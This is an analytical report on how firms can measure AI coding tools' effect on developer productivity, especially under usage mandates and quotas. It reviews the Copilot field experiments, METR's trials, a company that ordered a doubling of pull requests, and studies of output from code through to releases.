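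The example also keeps the list of tasks fixed, but people with a new tool often take on different work. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so productivity on the old tasks is up by 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so productivity on the new tasks is up by 50%. The increase in value lies between the two. It is 41% if value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, as METR assumes for illustration.

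This ordering holds if the engineer chooses tasks to produce the most value, but a quota gives the engineer a different aim. Suppose the engineer needs to show more AI use and so spends six hours a day on pull requests, producing 12 pull requests and only two documents. That work would have taken 14 hours without AI, so productivity on the new tasks is up by 75%, while value is up by only 22%. The firm gets less value than it would without the quota, even though measured productivity is higher.

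### Three experiments with early Copilot

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025; published in *Management Science* in 2026) analysed three randomised field experiments with GitHub Copilot. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the experiments in 2022 and 2023 to help decide how widely to adopt the tool.

Copilot at that time only suggested code as developers typed, so the results are out of date for today's agents. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared successive kinds of tool using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They estimate that autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by about 40%, and that autocomplete and agents together raised it by 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%. The older experiments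 are still useful for their method, because their analysis had to account for people who didn't use the tool they were offered.

Microsoft gave a randomly chosen half of its participating developers access to the tool and told them by email. Only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised take-up, the share of those offered the tool who used it, to 42.5% within another two weeks. Accenture added a training session and asked managers to encourage their teams. The third firm invited everyone within about six weeks, but in random order, so that developers still waiting could serve as a comparison group.

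| Company | Developers analysed | Take-up among those offered Copilot | Effect of use on weekly pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 44% after 29 weeks | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 316 | 62% after 21 weeks | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Third firm | 3,030 | Roughly 60% to 70% eventually | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either side of each estimate. Copilot probably helped, but the gain could have been small or very large, and only Microsoft's result is statistically significant on its own. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. That experiment estimated a 39% fall, with a standard error of 37 points, and had poor records of who used Copilot. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%. *Adoption and Impact of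 Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's own developers, notes that some other field experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests, while another found a significant rise.

The estimates in the table are for people who used Copilot, but the companies randomised only who was offered it. Comparing users with non-users would bring back selection bias. Comparing everyone offered Copilot with everyone else avoids that bias, but it dilutes the effect with people who never tried it. Cui and colleagues instead used the random offer as an "instrument", meaning something that changes who uses the tool but has no other connection with how much they produce. The basic formula is:

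effect of use = change in output ÷ change in take-up

Suppose an offer persuades half of a group to use a tool, and those people each produce 20% more. The other half's output doesn't change, so the group's average output rises by 10%. Dividing 10% by one half recovers the 20%.

Cui and colleagues estimated that at Accenture, before the comparison group had access, the offer raised pull requests by 9.4% and use raised them by 18.7%. These figures imply an average gap in take-up of about 50 percentage points. At Microsoft, the estimates were 3.9% for the offer and 22.2% for use, which imply an average gap of only 18 points. The gap was small because most people signed up late. None of the four estimated effects is statistically significant. They differ from those in the table because the table also uses data from later months and gives more weight to periods when the gap was large.

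The formula estimates the effect on people whom the offer persuaded to use the tool. It doesn't cover those who ignored the offer, who are the people a mandate would force to use it. Cui and colleagues point out that the persuaded developers may have been those with the most to gain, or less active ones with less to gain. The effect of a mandate could therefore be larger or smaller than 26%.

The study also shows how hard it is to correct for selection without an experiment. Cui and colleagues also estimated the gains using difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among others over the same period. This method put the gain at 53% at Accenture, where the experiment found 18%, and at 8% at Microsoft, where the experiment found 27%. The confidence intervals are wide, so chance may explain part of these gaps. Still, a firm that knows its enthusiasts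 adopted first can't just lower its estimate, because the estimate may already be too low.

### When a quota also raises effort

The instrument is valid only if it affects output solely through use of the tool. That is a fair assumption for an email inviting people to try Copilot, but a poor one for a quota, because employees who learn that their managers are tracking AI use may also work harder.

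Suppose a firm imposes a quota on a random half of its teams. Take-up in those teams rises 50 points above that in the others, and output rises by 10%. Of that 10%, 4 points come from pressure, since people stay later and put off work that nobody counts. The formula gives:

10% ÷ 0.5 = 20%

But the tool contributed only 6 points of the increase, so its effect on the people who took it up is:

6% ÷ 0.5 = 12%

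Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. Because the firm assigned the quota at random, it can be confident that the quota raised output by 10%, but it can't tell how much of that increase came from the tool.

Dividing by take-up also magnifies the error. In this example, a 4-point gain from extra effort inflates the estimate by 8 points. If the quota had raised take-up by only 25 points, the same gain would have inflated it by 16. The error is therefore largest where a quota produces the least new use, for example at a firm where most people already used the tool.

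A quota can also make the tool look worse than it is. If people spend time on pointless queries, as they did at MedTech, their output falls and the formula counts that loss as an effect of the tool. Pretended use also lowers the estimate. Cui and colleagues counted developers as adopters from their first use of Copilot, even if they later stopped, so under a quota their definition would include people who open the tool only to be counted. If these people make up 10 of the 50 points of extra take-up, the tool's 6 points of output come from the other 40, and its effect on real users is 15%. The formula's 20% is still too high, but by less, because the two errors partly cancel out.

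The Accenture experiment may have had a mild version of this problem. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers there might have used Copilot mainly to satisfy their managers, while those at Microsoft were freer to adopt it because they expected it to help. They offer this as one possible reason the estimate was lower at Accenture. The managers' encouragement could also have changed how hard people worked, and the training could have had effects of its own. A comparison of three companies that differed in many other ways cannot separate these explanations.

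Most firms don't assign their mandates at random, so researchers often rely on differences in when firms adopt AI tools. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different dates. They found that both raised coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output. Firms that hadn't yet adopted a tool can show what would have happened without it. But if some firms introduced a tool and a quota in the same month, the estimated effect of the tool also includes the effect of the quota.

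### METR's late-2025 trial

The best evidence of how comparison groups break down comes from a trial with no mandate. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began that August with newer tools.

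The second trial had 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. They chose tasks from their own projects and described each one before METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it. The developers then recorded how long each task took.

METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate is 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. The trial was fairly small for effects of this size. Lijo calculates that reliably detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks if they varied as much as those in METR's first trial.

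The result for the returning developers also depends on how the savings are averaged. METR's method gives a proportional saving the same weight whether the task is long or short. Lijo gets a 25% reduction by comparing total hours, which gives long tasks more weight. Lijo found only nine returning developers in the data, so neither number is strong evidence.

A larger problem is that METR lost many of the people and tasks for which AI probably mattered most. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand. This is the withholding described in the invented example, though METR thinks it affected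 only a minority of developers and tasks.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A developer who would tolerate working without AI for $150 might well refuse for $50, so the loss of volunteers doesn't measure only growing reliance on AI. METR believes, based on its interviews and surveys, that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and the pay cut contributed. The trial can't separate the two effects because pay and expectations changed at the same time.

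Some developers also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, 50 minutes on another task while it runs, and five minutes checking the result. The task took an hour by the clock but only 10 minutes of the developer's attention. Recording the hour makes AI appear to save much less labour than it did, while recording 10 minutes leaves out any time lost in switching between tasks.

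Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had forbidden AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mainly abandon long tasks, the finished tasks without AI will be shorter on average, and AI will appear to save less time. Developers also reported that the quality of their work, including how much documentation or testing they added, sometimes depended on whether they had used AI.

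METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real benefit to these developers. It thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. Its reasoning depends partly on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. If they withhold tasks from the experiment because they overrate AI, rather than because it would save them many hours, the missing tasks resemble the rest, and leaving them out biases the estimates less.

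Using METR's data, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI reduced task time by 6% across all the developers. The estimated reduction was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. So the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. But TFD gave no measure of uncertainty and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger gap.

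TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raised the overall saving to about 20%. The assumption was chosen to favour AI, but the result is still much less than the tenfold saving that one developer described. Calculations on the remaining data can't rule out that the missing tasks were more extreme than anything METR observed.

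### From reluctant volunteers to required use

METR's trial shows that people become less willing to serve as a comparison group as they come to rely on a tool. Microsoft similarly ended an experiment with early Copilot ahead of schedule because developers in the comparison group wanted access. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and found that the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and an AI model had estimated the salaries. But if the figure is even roughly right, researchers will have to pay people a lot to work without AI.

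There is good reason to infer that requiring nearly everyone to use AI also removes the comparison group. The developers who avoided METR's trial were those keenest on AI, so the trial probably underestimated AI's benefit. Under a mandate, however, the few remaining non-users may be exempt, have unsuitable work or object to AI, so comparing users with them could make the tool look better or worse than it is.

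If everyone complies with a mandate, the firm can compare its results only with its own past. A study by He and colleagues followed developers from before most of them used AI until AI tools wrote most of their code, so the share of work that could serve as a comparison without AI shrank over the study. Demirer and colleagues faced a related problem on GitHub, where people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately, so they matched each adopter with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. A firm could do the same, but last year's staff had neither the tool nor the mandate, so the comparison would again combine the effects of both.

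### What compulsory use can add

METR could only ask developers to work without AI, but an employer can require it. If a firm randomly requires some teams to use a tool and bars others from using it, staff can't sort themselves into groups by how much they like it. The firm can also apply the rule to every task, so staff can't choose which tasks to leave out of the comparison. Compulsory use can therefore remove self-selection, provided the teams barred from the tool are comparable to the others and don't use it anyway.

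A mandate could make these estimates much more precise. In Microsoft's experiment, the estimated effect of offering Copilot had a standard error of 3.8 points. Estimating the effect of using Copilot meant dividing that effect by the small gap in take-up between the groups, which raised the standard error to 22 points. If everyone in the group offered Copilot had used it from the start and nobody in the comparison group had, the standard error for the effect of use would have been about 3.8 points. The result would also have covered the developers who ignored the emails.

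Such an experiment measures the effect of compulsory use, which is 15% in the invented example. It can't show that the firm would save 25% by letting staff choose. To find out whether the mandate is a good idea, the firm also needs a group with optional access. The pressure problem remains if managers watch only the teams that have to use the tool.

Staff who have relied on AI for a year may also have become slower without it. One developer in METR's late-2025 trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If staff in the comparison group have slowed in this way, the experiment would measure what the firm would lose by withdrawing the tool now, rather than what it gained by introducing it. That figure is more useful for deciding whether to renew the licences, but it would overstate how much the tool improved on the old way of working.

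Where nobody will work without AI, researchers can compare people who have more AI help with people who have less. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight working hours to make the same piece of model-training code run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not withhold tasks that suited AI.

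The result can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and it covers only one task. But it is the right kind of comparison for a firm that has already decided to use AI and wants to know whether a more expensive model is worth paying for. Microsoft faced this kind of choice when it made a cheaper model the default for its staff. A firm could run a similar test without exempting anyone from its mandate.

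## What happened when a firm ordered a doubling of pull requests

The most detailed evidence on how a mandate affects output comes from a business software company that, in June 2025, gave its engineers a year to double their merged pull requests. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers through 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not cap spending on AI tools, had many new codebases and was already enthusiastic about AI, so a typical firm should probably expect less.

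The company hit its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month between January and April 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active in both periods went from 22.9 to 49.3, so new hires don't explain the rise. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. Because the company had ordered developers to open more pull requests, the count alone can't show that AI doubled productivity.

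### Comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month

Developers at the company started using AI at different times, some before the order. He and colleagues dated each person's start from Cursor and Claude Code usage logs, then used those dates in a difference-in-differences comparison. Their estimation sample has 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the logs, 451 used AI at some point and 113 never did.

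Three invented developers show how it works.

| Pull requests per month | May | September | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who starts using AI in July | 20 | 30 | 36 |
| Ben, who starts in November | 25 | 30 | 36 |
| Carl, who never starts | 10 | 12 | 12 |

Ana's output rises by 50% between May and September. Ben and Carl, who are not using AI yet, each produce 20% more over the same months, perhaps because a big release is due. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the estimated effect of AI on Ana's output is a 25% gain. Carl's much lower output doesn't affect the estimate, because the method compares changes in output rather than levels.

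The effect of Ben's start in November is harder to judge. His output rises by 20% between September and December. Comparing him with Carl, whose output stays flat, gives an effect of 20%. Comparing him with Ana gives no effect, because her output also rises by 20% as she keeps getting better with the tool. The standard model mixes both comparisons, so its estimate can be wrong when gains are still growing. The study therefore also uses two newer estimators, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted.

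Their standard model with month effects is:

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month effect + β × adopted + error

"Adopted" is 0 before a developer first uses AI and 1 afterwards, and β is the effect of adoption in log points. A coefficient of 0.20 means that adoption multiplies output by e^0.20, or about 1.22. The month effect accounts for changes that affected everyone in a given month, such as a holiday or a company-wide push.

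The 113 developers who never adopted AI matter most towards the end of the period, when nearly everyone else had started using it and few other developers could serve as a comparison. They also let the researchers trace the effect month by month after adoption. With adopters alone, the model could not separate experience with the tool from the passage of time, because a developer's identity and the calendar month together determine how long that developer has used AI.

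### Several growth figures for one firm

The study contains several numbers that are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2.09 times | Raw rise in pull requests per active developer |
| 2.31 times | Raw rise on the company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, including months with none |
| 1.46 times | Estimated gain from adopting AI and using it as much as developers did by April 2026 |
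| About 12% | The part of that gain that arrives when a developer starts using AI |
| About 10% | Company-wide change at the date of the order (+0.09 log points), in a simpler model |
| 14% to 42% | Average effect of adoption as a single step, depending on the estimator |

He et al. treat 1.46 as their main estimate. Dividing 2.09 by 1.46 leaves a factor of 1.43, which the model does not attribute to individual adoption. Most of this growth came in early 2026, when output rose for adopters and non-adopters alike. Better models, AI review bots or AI tools missing from the logs may have caused it, but so may the approaching June deadline. He et al. conclude that AI raised the company's output by a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.09.

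That range is too narrow, because its lower end depends on the preferred model. When the researchers modeled the effect of adoption as a single step, the simplest model gave a 42% gain (+0.354 log points), and adding month effects cut it to 22% (+0.201). The two estimators that use only people who had not yet adopted for comparison gave 18% (+0.162) and 14% (+0.132). Neither is significant at the 5% level, although the second is at the 10% level. These figures may well be too low, because a single step poorly summarizes a gain that grows and the last two estimators rely on few people by 2026, but they still leave a good deal of doubt about the size of the effect.

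The order may have had an effect even though little changed on the date it was issued. If it persuaded developers to start using AI, the benefit would have come later, as each of them adopted it. Nobody can estimate that benefit from this company alone, because every developer received the order at the same time.

### Practice or better models

Most of the 46% gain comes from a term for accumulated use, which is the logarithm of the number of AI-written lines a developer had produced up to the previous month. Its coefficient is 0.025, so a developer who goes from no AI-written lines to 1,000 gains about 19%, while the next 1,000 lines add less than 2%. This helps to explain why the average gain does not climb steadily after the first month. It is estimated at 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine.

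The gains also varied widely between developers. The quarter who used AI most produced roughly three times as much after adoption, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. But heavy use may be a result of high output as well as a cause, since developers who ship more code have more occasions to use AI. The heavy users' output had also fluctuated widely before they adopted AI, so it is hard to estimate what they would have produced without it.

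He and colleagues found that the gain was more closely related to how much people had used AI than to how long ago they started, which fits the idea that people learn by using it. Demirer and colleagues used public code on GitHub to follow developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains held roughly steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues instead credit most of the growth to better models rather than learning.

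The company's data can't settle the disagreement. He and his colleagues tested whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after each of three model releases, and none of the three effects was significant. When they ran the same test on a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, the effect was about as large as one of the real ones. After the last release, only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use, so that comparison was very weak.

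If the gains come from practice, a mandate brings them forward by making people start earlier. If they come from better models, a firm that waited could have caught up quickly and saved the money it would have spent on weaker models.

### Whether the never-adopters are a fair comparison

The design assumes that, without AI, the adopters' output would have changed by the same proportion as the comparison group's. Economists call this assumption "parallel trends". He and colleagues find it plausible because the chief technology officer set one target for everyone, so developers who did not use AI faced the same pressure.

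But developers who don't use the AI tools the company promotes may also be less likely to respond to its pull request target. If the target led adopters to open 15% more pull requests and holdouts only 5% more, adopters would show an apparent gain of almost 10% (1.15/1.05) even if the tools did nothing, which is most of the 12% jump at adoption.

There is some evidence against this. In the months before adoption, developers' output did not differ significantly from the comparison group's trend, so a difference in effort could explain the result only if it began in the month each person started using AI. He and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't detect such a change. For example, an engineer might decide to take the target seriously, install Claude Code and start opening a separate pull request for every small fix. The model's estimate of AI's effect would then include the whole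 increase. Starting a new project could also inflate the estimate, since it is a natural time to try a new tool and developers also produce code quickly then.

The estimates by age of codebase are consistent with this explanation. Adoption raised output by an estimated 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. AI may work better on newer code, but developers may also have adopted it as they switched to newer, faster-moving projects.

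The logs did not record all AI use. Of the 113 never-adopters, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made, and another 87 developers had used AI before their recorded start. When He and colleagues corrected for both, the single-step estimate in the simplest model rose from 42% to 51%, and the change at the date of the order fell to nearly zero. The gaps in the logs had made AI look less useful than it was.

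The correction leaves 77 people in the comparison group, and the study doesn't establish why they never used AI. Some may have left the company before the tools spread, since the records begin in January 2024. A firm that compares AI users with its own non-users should find out who the non-users are before trusting the result.

### Four checks for gaming

He and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had met the target without doing more work.

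They first checked the timing. If people had started padding their pull request counts when the order came, output would have jumped across the company that summer. It rose by only about 10%, which makes a sudden, general response unlikely. This does not rule out pressure that built up as the deadline approached, or gaming that began when each person adopted AI.

Pull requests got larger, which wouldn't have happened if developers had only split the same changes into more pieces. The median size rose from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, while the number of files in each stayed about the same. Wordier AI code could still have hidden some splitting. The evidence that developers changed more code in total is also weak. Adoption raised the number of lines changed by an estimated 43% in the simpler model, but the estimate fell to 6% and was not statistically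 significant when month effects were included.

The third check sorted pull requests by type, using their titles and branch names. If developers had filled their quota with easy chores, maintenance work would have grown fastest. At the level of AI use in April 2026, new features grew by an estimated factor of 2.1, bug fixes by 2.6 and maintenance by 1.9, against 1.8 for all pull requests. So routine work did not drive the rise. But a third of the pull requests fitted no category, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, which makes their work easier to classify. The extra bug fixes may have cleared old faults or repaired new ones that AI had introduced, and the data did not include the company's records of reported bugs.

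Finally, He and colleagues used the times of commits, reviews and pull requests to estimate working time. Between early 2025 and April 2026, developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Extra days account for at most a fifth of the total gain in the simpler model. They could explain more of the initial jump, about a third in that model and about half with month effects. These estimates don't account for longer days. After adoption, the time between a developer's first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes, and any pull requests produced in that time count as higher output per day. Some of that increase probably doesn't reflect longer work, because every additional pull request leaves another timestamp.

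Together, the checks make it unlikely that the company reached its target mainly through tricks. People seem to have produced more code, and more of it was the kind a company wants, but none of the checks measured what the code was worth.

### What the target left out

The target counted merged pull requests but not the work of reviewing them. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

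The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. People also commented on fewer pull requests, down from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

The percentages don't show how much the volume grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number that received a written comment from a person rose from about 39 to 65.

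Whether this was a loss depends on how good the AI reviewers were. If they caught most of what an inattentive colleague would have caught, the company saved a lot of time. But researchers have only begun to test such tools, and people also learn how the code works by reviewing it, which they don't do when an AI approves it for them.

Human review can decline without a mandate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations and found that human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased. The most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", had a human review on fewer than 30% of their pull requests. Among other contributors, AI-assisted pull requests typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than the rest, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted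 the results by contributor. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for all kinds of pull request, including those with no detectable AI use.

The pull requests that people at the company still reviewed took longer. AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from 63 hours before the surge. The figure for all pull requests improved in early 2026 only because more of them skipped human review.

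The target also took no account of cost. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. If the 1.46 estimate is right, AI accounted for about 14 of the average developer's 44 pull requests in April 2026, at roughly $61 each. At the lowest single-step estimate of 14%, it accounted for five or six, at nearly $160 each. Both figures leave out spending on Cursor and the reviewers' time. Even so, $160 is not much to pay for a useful feature, so whether the tools were worth the money depends far more on what the extra pull requests achieved than on the price of tokens.

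The available evidence on quality is mildly reassuring. Reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, did not rise as a share of the total. AI-written work was 5.3 percentage points more likely than other work to be followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author. But it was also 4.8 points more likely to be followed by a new feature, so these authors seem to have been busier in general rather than especially busy fixing bugs.

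A revert happens only when someone notices a problem soon enough and chooses to undo the change. Most outages don't show up as reverts, and thinner review can also affect how soon a firm notices a fault. Reverts also don't measure how hard the code will be to change in two years. He and colleagues found no sudden collapse in quality, but a slow decline would probably not have appeared in their data.

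### Heavy weeks and light weeks at Microsoft

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) found a gain of similar size in a much larger group, with a different method. It used records from 16,223 engineers in Microsoft's cloud and AI organisation over 43 weeks of 2025. Nearly everyone there already had Copilot, so the researchers compared each engineer's weeks of heavy use with their weeks of no use. They measured use by counting prompts, suggestions and accepted suggestions.

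| Copilot interactions in the week | Pull requests compared with a week of no use |
|---|---|
| 1 to 41 | +21% |
| 42 to 164 | +39% |
| 165 or more | +41% |

Busy weeks could raise both Copilot use and the number of pull requests, so Heilman and colleagues held constant the time each engineer spent in coding software and in a web browser, and looked for other signs that busy periods were behind the result. If a team deadline had driven it, an engineer's Copilot use should also have predicted how much teammates produced, but that association was only 1% to 2%. Use of Microsoft's AI assistant in Word, Outlook and similar programs had almost no association with output. The association between Copilot use and pull requests was strongest for pull requests that touched seven or more files, at 70% in the heaviest weeks, which is hard to reconcile with engineers splitting their work into smaller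 pull requests.

These tests cannot rule out differences in the work itself. An engineer who spends one week on a well-defined feature and the next on an obscure fault will probably use Copilot more and finish more pull requests in the first week. Heilman and colleagues excluded changes that touched only documentation and settings, which made the association stronger, but the remaining changes could still differ in difficulty.

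The flattening between moderate and heavy use also has more than one possible explanation. Copilot may have little more to offer after about 40 interactions a week. Padding would produce the same pattern, because pointless queries move a week into the heavy-use group without adding pull requests.

The researchers held coding time constant, so they measured the change in output for a given amount of coding time, which may differ from the change in total output. For example, an engineer who normally finishes 10 pull requests in 20 hours of coding might need only 10 hours with Copilot. Pull requests double if the engineer spends the other 10 hours writing more code, but stay at 10 if the engineer spends them in meetings, even though output per coding hour doubles in both cases. Heilman and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound on the total effect, provided that engineers don't systematically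 move the time they save to other work.

The two companies' similar figures, 46% and 41%, are partly a coincidence. He and colleagues count any extra days worked after adoption as part of AI's effect, while Heilman and colleagues try to exclude them. The first figure describes the change since a developer began using AI, while the second compares weeks of heavy AI use with weeks of no use among developers who already had the tool. Neither study was randomised. Cui and colleagues ran a randomised study and found a smaller effect, 26%, but they tested a much weaker tool.

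### From code to finished software

Both studies counted pull requests, which come roughly in the middle of making software. Developers write lines of code in files, save sets of changes as commits, bundle commits into pull requests, and eventually publish a release that people can install. Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect of AI at each of these stages. The table shows the change between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption.

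| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer | Agents that work on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

Adding across a row gives the effect of using all three kinds of tool. Demirer and colleagues add 36%, 109% and 34% to get a rise of about 180% in commits. The 30% rise in releases covers only the first two columns, because an agent working on its own can't publish a release. Commits rose by about 145% with those same two kinds of tool, which is still much more than releases did.

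A firm could therefore truthfully report that the same agents had raised output by 741%, 65% or 20%, depending on whether it counted lines of code, pull requests or releases. Lines of code grow the most, partly because AI writes long-winded code. Later stages depend on decisions that the tools sped up less, such as whether a change is correct, whether it fits with everyone else's work and whether the product is ready. If the company with the doubling target had the same ratio of pull requests to releases as these developers, its 46% gain in pull requests would have come with about 14% more releases. This is only an illustration, because He and colleagues had no release records and a company may organise its work quite differently.

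Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If output at one stage is multiplied by A and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly a stage responds to a small increase in what it receives, and σ measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. With σ this low, code and human effort are a little like bicycle frames and wheels, in that extra frames are no use without more wheels.

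Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting that into the formula gives a 54% rise in files, and using each result as the input to the next stage gives rises of 30% for commits, 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases. These are fairly close to the measured effects. If A were infinite, so that writing code took no time, the predicted rise in releases would still be only a little over 9%. In this model, a firm that already has autocomplete would therefore get almost no additional releases from writing code even faster.

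The model's two parameters were chosen to fit just five numbers, and it assumes that people don't move their time to the stages that need it, although they would in a real firm. Agents did better than the model predicts at several later stages, which suggests they also help with work beyond writing code. Demirer told MIT Sloan that firms should look at where people spend too much of their time and ask whether AI can help there. At the company with the doubling target, review would have been one such place.

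The estimates for releases are also the least certain in the study. Demirer and colleagues had to leave out developers who had published no releases in the weeks before adoption, which removed most of the sample. Only 2,800 of the roughly 17,300 Claude Code users in the commit analysis remained. Some of the difference between the results for commits and releases may therefore arise because the two analyses covered different developers. Releases rose 29% for Claude Code but barely changed for the two other products that they analysed separately. Half a year may also be too short for the extra code to reach a release.

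The large percentages for commits also need caution because they average each person's percentage change. With agents that work alongside the developer, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. Full-time engineers at a company probably resemble the most active quarter. People may also adopt a tool just as they are getting busy. Developers who took up Docker, a widely used non-AI tool, made 23% more commits in the long run, and Demirer and colleagues use this as an upper limit on how much such timing could have inflated their results.

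People also have to want the software that gets released. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Total downloads of new Google Play Store apps and Chrome extensions did not increase either. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were worse or whether people had not found them yet.

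## What developers report about their own productivity

A firm that distrusts its usage counts and output figures can ask its developers whether AI helps them. The answers can mislead because developers misjudge how much time they save, because they say what their employer wants to hear, or because those who disagree don't reply. A mandate doesn't necessarily make developers worse at judging their own time, but it gives them reasons to change their answers or stay silent. An anonymous survey may make them more candid, but it won't correct their honest mistakes.

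### Developers who thought they were faster

METR's first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), measured honest misjudgement directly. From February to June 2025, METR paid 16 developers to work on open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

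As in METR's later trial, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Before they did so, the developer forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers also offered outside experts money to predict the result accurately.

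| Source | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

METR (2026) gives an interval of 2% to 39% for the measured increase in task time. The slowdown may have been slight, but even a 2% increase is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they believed AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but on average it had raised it to 119.

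The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They could tell a long task from a short one, but they couldn't tell whether AI had shortened a task, because nobody does the same task both with and without it. After many hours of using the tools, their estimate of the time AI saved them had only fallen from 24% to 20%. This casts doubt on the view that compulsory practice teaches staff what a tool is worth. Practice may well make them better at using it, but they can still misjudge how much time it saves.

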